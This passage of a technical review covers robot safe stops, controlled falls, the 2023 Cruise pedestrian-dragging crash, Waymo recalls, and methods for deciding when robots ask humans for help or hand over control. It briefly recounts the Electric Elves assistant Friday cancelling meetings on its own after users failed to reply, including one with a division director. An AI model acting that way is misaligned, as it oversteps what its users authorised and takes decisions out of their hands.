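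While the robot works, the network continuously estimates V and triggers a stop when the estimate falls below α. This threshold has to be high because the robot is already leaving the region from which it can stop reliably when the estimate crosses it. If α were 0.5, the robot would begin stopping only when it had about an even chance of falling. But a very high α would interrupt useful work unnecessarily. The network is also specific to one stopping routine and to a known task and environment.

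*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a stopping system that does not need retraining for each task. When a stop command arrives, the software decides whether the robot should keep trying to stand or switch to a falling routine. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states, taken from recorded human movements outside the system's training data. The test was deliberately hard, so the success rate is a poor guide to how often a robot would fall in ordinary factory work, and it cannot replace a certified failure rate.

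### Falling on purpose

A robot can still reduce the damage from a fall it cannot avoid. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares an active falling routine with switching the motors to zero torque, which is roughly what a conventional emergency stop would do. With zero torque, the robot had the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods compared, with several impact peaks above 400 newtons.

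*SafeFall* (2025) uses two learned networks. A small one monitors the robot's movements and predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. The second, which controls the fall, stays inactive until then so that it does not interfere with the robot's attempts to regain balance. Once active, it spreads the impact over more time and more of the body and keeps fragile parts away from the ground. The researchers tested it on a full-size humanoid in backward falls, sideways falls and forward falls off a step, and also tripped the robot with a rope while it ran at 3 m/s.

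The best way for a robot to fall can differ from the best way for a person. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that metal neither absorbs an impact well nor heals. Through trial and error in training, the robot learned to form a triangle with its arm, which distributed the load over several joints, and to spread its legs, which lowered its centre of mass. Padding also helps. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protectors learned to turn so that the protected parts landed first, and it fell repeatedly without structural damage. Its training relied on demonstrations because ordinary trial-and-error learning often failed to settle on a usable movement.

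These results mostly concern damage to the robot. A person standing next to it needs to know which way it will fall. A routine that turns the robot to protect its head could turn it towards that person, so a falling routine cannot replace the light curtain.

Safety standards do not yet cover robots that must actively balance. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, while the main standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It had a working draft in June 2025 and had opened consultation on a committee draft by June 2026, which is still well short of a published standard. *How global safety standards for humanoid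 robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

The draft covers workplaces closed to the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, but a robot that walks by itself and sometimes passes control to a person appears to remain within the scope. A second part will cover how companies install such robots for particular jobs.

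### Carrying on after damage

A robot with a broken leg may still be able to limp home. In the best-known demonstration, *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015), a six-legged robot learned to walk again within about two minutes of being damaged. It searched a map of gaits that the researchers had prepared beforehand.

They built the map with a simulation of the intact robot. They described each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs spent on the ground, on a five-step scale from never to always, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. A search program found gaits for about 13,000 of these combinations and kept the fastest one it found for each. The map therefore included many gaits that hardly used a particular leg.

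After an injury, the robot went through these steps:

1. It took the speeds in the map as predictions of how fast each gait would be, and tried the most promising one for a few seconds.
2. It measured its actual speed.
3. It corrected the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits. Predictions for very different gaits hardly changed.
4. It chose the next gait by the highest value of μ + κσ, where μ is the predicted speed, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ is a constant that sets how much the robot favours uncertain gaits.
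5. It stopped searching when the best gait it had tried reached at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait that uses all six legs equally, but the injured robot manages only 0.10 m/s. The software lowers its predictions for similar gaits and tries one that rarely uses the broken leg, which reaches 0.22 m/s. If the highest remaining prediction is now 0.24 m/s, the robot stops searching once a gait reaches 0.216 m/s, so it keeps the second gait.

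The robot never identified which leg had broken. It needed only to measure how well each gait worked, so it could not act on a wrong diagnosis. The method worked for five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, but it depends on failed attempts doing little harm. A low six-legged robot on a flat floor can safely try several bad gaits, whereas a humanoid might fall on the first one, and any robot near an edge should stay where it is.

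Later work does not need a prepared map. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains one neural network on a large number of randomly generated simulated robots. As a robot moves, the network adjusts its control using a long record of the robot's recent movements and their results. The same network controlled several real robots, including after motor failures and changes in weight, and used falls in early attempts to do better in later ones. This makes adaptation faster and more general, but the robot still learns partly by failing. The 2025 and 2026 work on controlled falling and stopping helps by making such failures less destructive and predicting when a humanoid can still stop safely.

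### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A robot that has just hit something often cannot experiment to find out what happened, so it has to act on its best interpretation. In San Francisco, a Cruise car misjudged what had happened and seriously worsened an accident while trying to reach its minimal risk condition.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, Cruise's driverless car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove off. A pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Exponent reconstructed the following sequence, with times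 measured from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again. |
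| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state. |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent thought it might not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman stresses Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the impact completely. He adds that the car had data on both the pedestrian and the Nissan and could have slowed down earlier in response to the developing danger.

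The second movement is much less disputed. After a collision, Cruise's software used the object positions it had tracked just before to estimate where on the car the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying too close to the front of the car for the relevant laser sensors to detect her properly. Only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and classified the crash as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact like this one, it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

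The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mistake in its digital map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find a better one. The car reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. Its left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

Better recognition of people would not necessarily have prevented this. According to the Exponent analysis that Cruise released, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it chose its response to a collision. It had allowed for the car having hit a person, but had her position wrong. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the accident, and the car carried out the manoeuvre its designers had intended for a different kind of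 crash.

The car finally stopped because her body resisted its movement and one wheel turned differently from the others, which the software classified as a malfunction. The car still had not detected a person underneath. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the car had paused for just over three seconds after it first stopped, they could have connected before it moved again, although they would have needed longer to understand the pictures. Koopman argues that a car should pause like this after any detected collision, and should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car. He suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets encouraged Cruise to design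 them to clear the lane quickly. He has to infer this because Exponent's reasons for the pull-over rules are blacked out in the public version.

A simple calculation supports waiting. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of dragging that person, and B the harm of blocking the lane while a remote operator looks. Moving off is better only if p × H is less than B. If dragging someone is a thousand times worse than blocking the lane for a minute, the software should move the car only when p is below 0.1 per cent. It cannot put p that low when the car has just hit an object and lost track of it. Staying put would have been right after a frontal impact and only mildly inconvenient after a side impact, so the car could have made a good choice without correctly identifying the type of impact.

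Factory safety rules already cover this by requiring a manual reset, as the Siemens work cell did after every stop. But the Cruise car restarted by itself after a twentieth of a second. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the company described the defect as software that could make a car try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

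### When a safe state buys time for a person

A safe state gives a person more time to take over, for as long as the machine can hold that state. A braked factory arm can wait indefinitely and a healthy spacecraft in safe mode can wait for weeks, but the drone in the example above could hover for only a minute. A humanoid can stand only while its battery, motors and balancing software work, so a fault in any of these can leave less time to take over just when the robot needs help.

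Waiting also has to be safe for whatever is around the robot. A delivery robot that stops in front of a fire door during an evacuation is dangerous even if it has plenty of battery left. The same problem may stop more than one robot at once, as when a network failure strands several driverless taxis in one street. Designers can easily miss this risk if they test one vehicle at a time.

Reaching a safe state also carries risks. A drone may hit a crane on its way home, and a car may cross a cycle lane to reach the kerb. The danger is greatest when the manoeuvre relies on the failed part, for example when a drone with a faulty position signal tries to fly back to its take-off point. A cautiously designed robot picks a state it can reach with equipment it has confirmed to be working, even if another state would be more convenient. If the cause of the problem is uncertain, the robot prefers a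 state that would be acceptable under each plausible explanation.

The machine then has to stay in that state until an authorized person releases it, and the people nearest to it may not have that authority. Emergency responders reached the car about eight minutes after the San Francisco collision and needed it to stay still while they freed the pedestrian. They had to use the car's communication link to ask Cruise's remote staff in Arizona to keep it still.

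## How a robot decides when to call a person

A safe state gives a person time to help, but the robot first has to call that person. It can fail to detect that it is near the limit of what it can handle, or it can detect this and then choose badly between asking, waiting and acting alone. Detecting the limit is a measurement problem. The right choice depends on how much better a person's decision would be than the robot's, how long the answer will take, and how much harm the delay would cause.

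A robot can ask a person a question and stay in control, or it can ask the person to take over. Much of the research is about questions, but the reasoning about when to ask also applies to takeovers.

### Measuring uncertainty with KnowNo

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model that plans the robot's steps will usually pick one anyway, and it may be very confident in a wrong choice. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to ask a person, without assuming that the confidence is accurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability.

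The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and KnowNo keeps those that reach a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks an option or stops the robot.

The threshold comes from a calibration procedure:

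1. The designers collect N example situations of the kind the robot will meet, and a person marks the right option in each.
2. For each example, the software calculates the score κ = 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means the model gave the right option little confidence.
3. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the designers will accept. This score is q̂.
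4. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

With 400 examples and an accepted error rate of 15 per cent, q̂ is the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.7, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain, so the robot asks for help. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.8, only that option remains, so the robot goes ahead.

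This works because a new situation from the same source as the 400 examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. There is therefore at least a 341/401, or 85 per cent, chance that its score is no higher than the 341st, in which case the right option is in the set. This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. Ren and colleagues used a stricter version that holds for their particular 400 examples with 99 per cent probability.

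With a poor model, the guarantee still holds, but the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo needed help in 67 per cent of cases with Google's PaLM-2L model. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, it needed help in 86 per cent but still met its target.

A robot with an 85 per cent chance of getting each of three independent steps right will complete all three only 61 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, using the model's lowest confidence in any correct step as its confidence in the sequence.

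In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which the language model knew only in part. With KnowNo set to a target success rate of 75 per cent, the robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. It asked at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their combined confidence reached a set level, asked at 72 per cent of steps and succeeded about as often. Ren and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

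In the kitchen tests, KnowNo arrived at the right plan in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of step. It assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that it can carry out the step it chooses, and that the person answers correctly. It also treats all errors alike, so a fire in the microwave counts the same as a block in the wrong place.

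### Detecting that a task is going wrong

A robot that has chosen the right bowl can still miss it with its gripper. Failure detectors look for such errors while a learned policy is running. They typically calculate a failure score at each moment and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Some detectors take the score from inside the policy. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on multitask detectors such as *SAFE* (2025), which look for signs of failure in the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the network's internal signals lie from a reference set of normal ones, allowing for how much each signal usually varies. It combines this with a measure of whether the robot's successive plans agree. For example, the policy π0 plans 50 movements at a time but carries out only the first five before planning again, so each new plan overlaps with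 the old one. If the plans keep contradicting each other, the policy is probably in difficulty. Neither measure needs recordings of failures, which are expensive to collect. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 method for policies that learn by imitation, doesn't need them either.

Other detectors judge the likely result of an action. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of the robot's actions rather than recognising failures in images. *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. *Foresight* doesn't need access to the policy's internal signals, and it learns from recordings labelled only as successes or failures. But large world models are slow and hard to run on a robot's own computer, so *Foresight* is less suitable for fast movements.

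The threshold can change during a task, because a score that is normal while the arm is reaching for a cup may indicate a failure when the arm should be holding the cup. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets the threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs that the detector did not learn from. If the designers accept false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, the scores of about 95 per cent of successful runs should never cross the threshold. This limits false alarms, but the number of failures the detector catches depends on how clearly the scores of failing runs differ from those of successful ones.

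Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and 50 of them fail. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the failures and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the 950 successes gives 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so a person who is called finds nothing wrong about half the time.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. To measure this, *FailureSpot* labels recordings frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck, and when it recovered, if it did. Some policies correct their own mistakes, so calling a person at the first sign of trouble may be unnecessary. *VLA-FAIL* introduces a single measure that combines how accurate a detector is with how early it raises the alarm. Designers still have to consider the task, because a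 robot can try again after missing a cup but not after dropping it.

All these thresholds depend on the robot working in conditions like those of its calibration runs. *Foresight* lists this as a limitation, and *SAFECAST* trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered scenes to reduce the problem. This helps only with the kinds of change the designers included, but a robot most needs a person when something happens that they did not foresee.

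### The Electric Elves

Once a robot has detected a problem, it must decide what to do about it. An influential study of this decision came from office software. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Southern California built a system called the Electric Elves, which gave each member of their group a software assistant named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. It often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could judge this better but was not always available to answer.

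The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe first published in 2002, describes what went wrong. When Friday asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided by itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another overgeneralized from a few examples and cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

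Friday failed both when it waited too long and when it stopped waiting. The five-minute limit did not depend on how harmful a wrong decision would be, and each five-minute postponement looked harmless by itself. The researchers concluded that the software should plan the whole sequence in advance.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe called such a sequence a transfer-of-control strategy. It lists who may make the decision, in what order and for how long. For example, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then returns the decision to the software agent. A strategy can also include a D action, which gains time but has a drawback. Friday could postpone the meeting once, for long enough to make a difference. A robot could gain time by pulling over or setting down a load.

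The software chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome weighted by probability. For a strategy that asks a person and returns the decision to the robot at time T, this is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [Q_R − W(T)] ∫ₜ₌ᴛ^∞ P(t) dt,

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_R are the values of the human's and the robot's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until t. The first term covers answers that arrive in time. The second covers the cases where no answer has come by T and the robot decides for itself.

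Suppose answers arrive at a constant rate of 0.05 per second, so the average answer takes 20 seconds. The human's decision is worth 4 units more than the robot's, and waiting t seconds reduces the value of the outcome by 0.005t² units. Each extra second of waiting has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units. The loss from waiting grows by 0.01t units per second, which reaches 0.2 at 20 seconds. The robot should wait up to 20 seconds, then act alone if no answer has arrived. The table compares this limit with others.

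| Longest wait | Chance of an answer by then | Gain over acting alone at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 22% | 0.78 |
| 10 s | 39% | 1.21 |
| 20 s | 63% | 1.47 |
| 40 s | 86% | 1.08 |
| 60 s | 95% | 0.60 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

In this example, a robot that waits indefinitely always gets the better decision, but the penalty for waiting cancels the whole benefit. Asking is less worthwhile when the person answers more slowly. If the average answer took 100 seconds, the best time limit would be 4 seconds and the gain would be only 0.08, so even a small penalty for interrupting the person would make it better not to ask.

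If the robot can first park safely and reduce the penalty for waiting to 0.001t², the best time limit rises to 100 seconds and the gain to 3.21. Parking is then worth up to about 1.7 units. According to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, buying time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate. Extra time adds little when the person is very likely to answer soon or unlikely to answer at all.

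How long a robot should wait for an answer also depends on how the penalty for waiting grows. If it grows at a steady rate, each further second of waiting is worth as much as the last, so a robot that is right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when the penalty accelerates, as it does for a robot with a failing battery, or when an answer becomes less likely over time. Someone who has not replied after a minute, for example, may have left the room. The example above leaves out this second case because it assumes a constant answer rate.

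The Electric Elves' users also took different amounts of time to answer, averaging five minutes at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer. The final version of Friday therefore recalculated its strategy as circumstances changed, and it made thousands of such decisions over several months. Users could also forbid particular actions. This would be useful in a robot too, because a ban would still hold even if the designers had misjudged how much harm an action could do.

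### When the person may step in without being asked

Friday's users mostly waited for questions, but someone supervising a robot can also intervene unprompted. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a method called Flip-Team. The method uses a number, p, for the probability that a person's attempt to take over succeeds when the robot has not offered control. p represents the person's general readiness to step in, which may depend on trust, workload and the importance of the task.

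Let b be the amount that human control would save, h the cost to the person of taking over, and a the cost to the robot of arranging a handover. An unrequested takeover has an expected benefit of p × b, so it is worth attempting if b is at least h/p. A requested handover is certain to succeed but adds the cost a. It is the better choice once b exceeds a/(1 − p). Relying on the person to step in is therefore only sensible if p is at least

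p* = h/(h + a).

In Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so p* is 0.6. With an attentive operator whose p is 0.7, the robot should keep control if b is below about 0.43, leave the person to step in if b is between 0.43 and 0.67, and ask if b is above 0.67. With an operator whose p is 0.3, the robot should never rely on the operator taking over unasked. The software can estimate p from how often the operator has stepped in before.

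In a test on a simulated drone descending to a set height, Flip-Team had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the software did. Those are reductions of 6 and 11 per cent, but the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which doesn't match its results. The method with the highest cost, 55.3, called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target and took control back when the drone was close. This rule resembles a simple alarm. It did worse than never involving a person because it ignored the cost of each switch and the chance that the person would not respond.

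This is weak evidence about real operators. The simulated human was a control program with values of p that the researchers chose, and its readiness to intervene changed twice during the three-second descent. A real operator's attention does not follow such a timetable. The method is more useful for prompting a robot's designers to ask whether they are counting on someone to step in who probably won't.

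### Waymo's closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's driverless taxis can request information from a human agent about an unusual scene. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend, because the car remains in control and does not rely on the answer alone. This works only if the car's software detects that the scene is unusual.

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. They covered its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerned cars that entered closed motorway lanes and kept driving. AutoSpies' summary of the filings, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

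The second recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer. The software apparently did not retain the instruction to stop, which was still in force. In runtime assurance terms, the stop should have been latched, meaning held until the officer released the car or a remote agent had looked at the scene. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

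Earlier filings show that the cars had trouble both noticing hazards and responding to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted in July, gives two possible reasons why cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones. Either the software failed to recognise the zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, recognising roadworks more reliably would not have been enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, describes a clearer example of poor decision-making. On faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

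The July recall followed 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Cars missed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove between the cones marking closures near San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. The closed-lane incidents of October and November followed, so the software fix for known cases had not covered enough of the new ones.

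California banned Waymo's cars from its motorways in November, partly because one of them had tried to pass a rolling road block, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he met, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He didn't need to know the procedure, because he could tell that something unusual was happening and chose the cautious response. A robot could do the same if its measure of uncertainty rises in scenes its designers never collected. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this, because its error rate applies only to situations like the calibration examples.

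Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed the recall, so it took its cars off motorways across the United States. When a company cannot rely on a machine to detect a limit, it can keep the machine away from places where that limit matters.

### Asking too often or too late

Lowering a detector's threshold gives a person more time to respond but causes more false alarms. Suppose again that 50 of a robot's 1,000 tasks will fail unless a person answers in time, and that answers take 20 seconds on average.

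At a sensitive setting, the detector catches 90 per cent of failures a minute before they happen and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of the other tasks. The person answers within that minute 95 per cent of the time, which prevents about 43 failures, but there are also 95 false alarms. At a strict setting, the detector catches 95 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in only 1 per cent of the other tasks, but it gives just five seconds' warning. Only 22 per cent of answers arrive in time, so the person prevents about 10 or 11 failures, and there are 9 or 10 false alarms.

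The strict detector is more accurate, but most of its alarms come too late to help. The sensitive one prevents about 32 more failures but raises about 85 more false alarms. It is the better choice if one failure is worse than about three unnecessary interruptions, which is likely for a car and less likely for a robot that sorts toy food.

This calculation assumes that people keep answering at the same speed, but they may respond more slowly after many false alarms. If the average answer time rose to a minute, the sensitive setting would prevent about 28 failures, still many more than the strict one. The advantage could disappear if people stopped answering the alarms, or if one operator had to answer several robots at once.

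A robot that can stop safely avoids much of this trade-off. It can use the strict setting, stop when the alarm sounds and wait for an answer, as long as it can stop within the five seconds it has left. A drone with a low battery or a car in fast traffic is less able to stop and wait, so it needs to ask while still uncertain whether anything is wrong.

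## What happens when people are asked to take over

A robot that calls for help in time still depends on the person who answers. Someone who has spent an hour watching a machine work properly may respond late, or respond at once and do the wrong thing. The calculations about when to ask were based on an average delay followed by a good decision. Psychologists described these failures in industrial control rooms decades before cars could steer themselves. Most of the measurements since then come from driving simulators.

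### Why watching is harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators supervise automatic controls and step in when something goes wrong. Designers often automate such plants because they consider operators unreliable. Yet they leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, and give little thought to supporting them in that work.

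Physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has only been watching a plant may control it like a beginner after taking over. When a process has to reach a new level, such as a higher temperature, an experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, so the process swings around the target. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary operation requires. An operator who is out of practice will also struggle to interpret the result, because an odd reading could come from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

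Knowledge also fades without regular use, and people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

According to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't reliably notice changes after watching a display where very little happens for about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can detect changes instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

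A person who takes over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds has no such picture. A supervisor also can't really check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can.

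The work can also be boring yet carry a lot of responsibility, which Bainbridge considered one of the worst combinations. She knew of one automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual control unless managers were present.

### Losing track of the situation

People are out of the loop when they have lost track of a situation while watching a machine rather than controlling it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how this happens in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task using an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. The researchers varied how much control participants had, and measured participants' situation awareness (how well they knew and understood what was going on) and how long they took to decide after the expert system failed.

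People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered three explanations for the loss: people stop paying attention, get less feedback, or process information passively instead of using it to make decisions. They concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If so, a louder alarm or a better screen would not be enough, because the person could look at the right information without working anything out from it.

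*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task. The experiment divided the task into monitoring, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave different parts to the computer. When the computer carried out the actions, people performed best in normal operation but recovered worse from failures.

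A designer who measures only normal performance would therefore choose an arrangement that makes takeovers harder. For a robot, this favors guarded motion, because the operator keeps driving. Guarded motion is somewhat less efficient in normal operation, but the operator stays in practice and knows where the robot is.

### How long drivers take

Engineers grade car automation by level. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car signals. Level 3 drivers are therefore less aware of the road when they have to take over, and manufacturers need to know how long they take to get ready to drive again.

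*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. In each one, a car at level 2 or above drove with the driver's hands off the wheel until it asked for a takeover or something happened that required one. Takeover time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The researchers left out experiments in which the request and a visible hazard came at different moments, because they couldn't tell which one the driver had responded to.

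The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. Later papers sometimes describe these as 520 takeovers, which understates how much individual drivers vary. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause because everything else stayed the same. They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages and built a statistical model that allowed for differences between experiments. In the model's standard case, a level 3 car makes an urgent request with a sound, the driver is looking at something else but has free hands, and no other traffic affects the decision.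 For this case, the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. The table shows how that time changes when one condition changes.

| Change | Average difference within experiments | Takeover time in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has much more time | +1.35 s | 3.43 s |
| The driver is holding a device | +1.33 s | 2.71 s |
| The request is visual, without sound | +1.41 s | 2.66 s |
| The driver has to allow for other traffic | +0.49 s | 2.58 s |
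| The driver has no visual task | −0.29 s | 1.95 s |
| The driver has taken over once before | −1.00 s | not in the model |

The within-experiment figures for sound and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding a device adds 26 per cent and other traffic adds 20 per cent, so the predicted time for a driver holding a device in traffic is about 3.25 seconds. If the situation is also less urgent, the prediction rises to about 5.2 seconds.

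Handheld devices can delay a takeover because the driver has to put them down. Another study by Zhang's group found that moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Tasks that load the mind but leave the eyes and hands free had no significant effect on takeover time in the model. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, found mixed results for such tasks. A demanding conversation may distract drivers from the road, but it may also keep them alert. In one experiment, drivers who were on the phone braked sooner than those with nothing to do.

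Age had no clear effect either, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly, but they may compensate by taking over sooner than they need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

The effect of urgency is the hardest to interpret, because takeover time reflects what people choose to do as well as what they are able to do. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with more time check their mirrors and settle into their seats first. If a manufacturer measures a takeover time of 3 seconds with a 7-second budget, its drivers might be able to take over faster, and they might take longer if given 15 seconds.

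### Why the slowest drivers should set the time budget

A few drivers take much longer than the median to take over. The average is useful mainly because it indicates how widely takeover times vary. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and the standard deviation. When drivers braked for a bright red stop sign, the average was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation 0.24 seconds. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, they were 19.8 and 9.3 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would take about 1.4 seconds in the first case and 38 seconds in the second. Anything that slows the average driver is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers by more.

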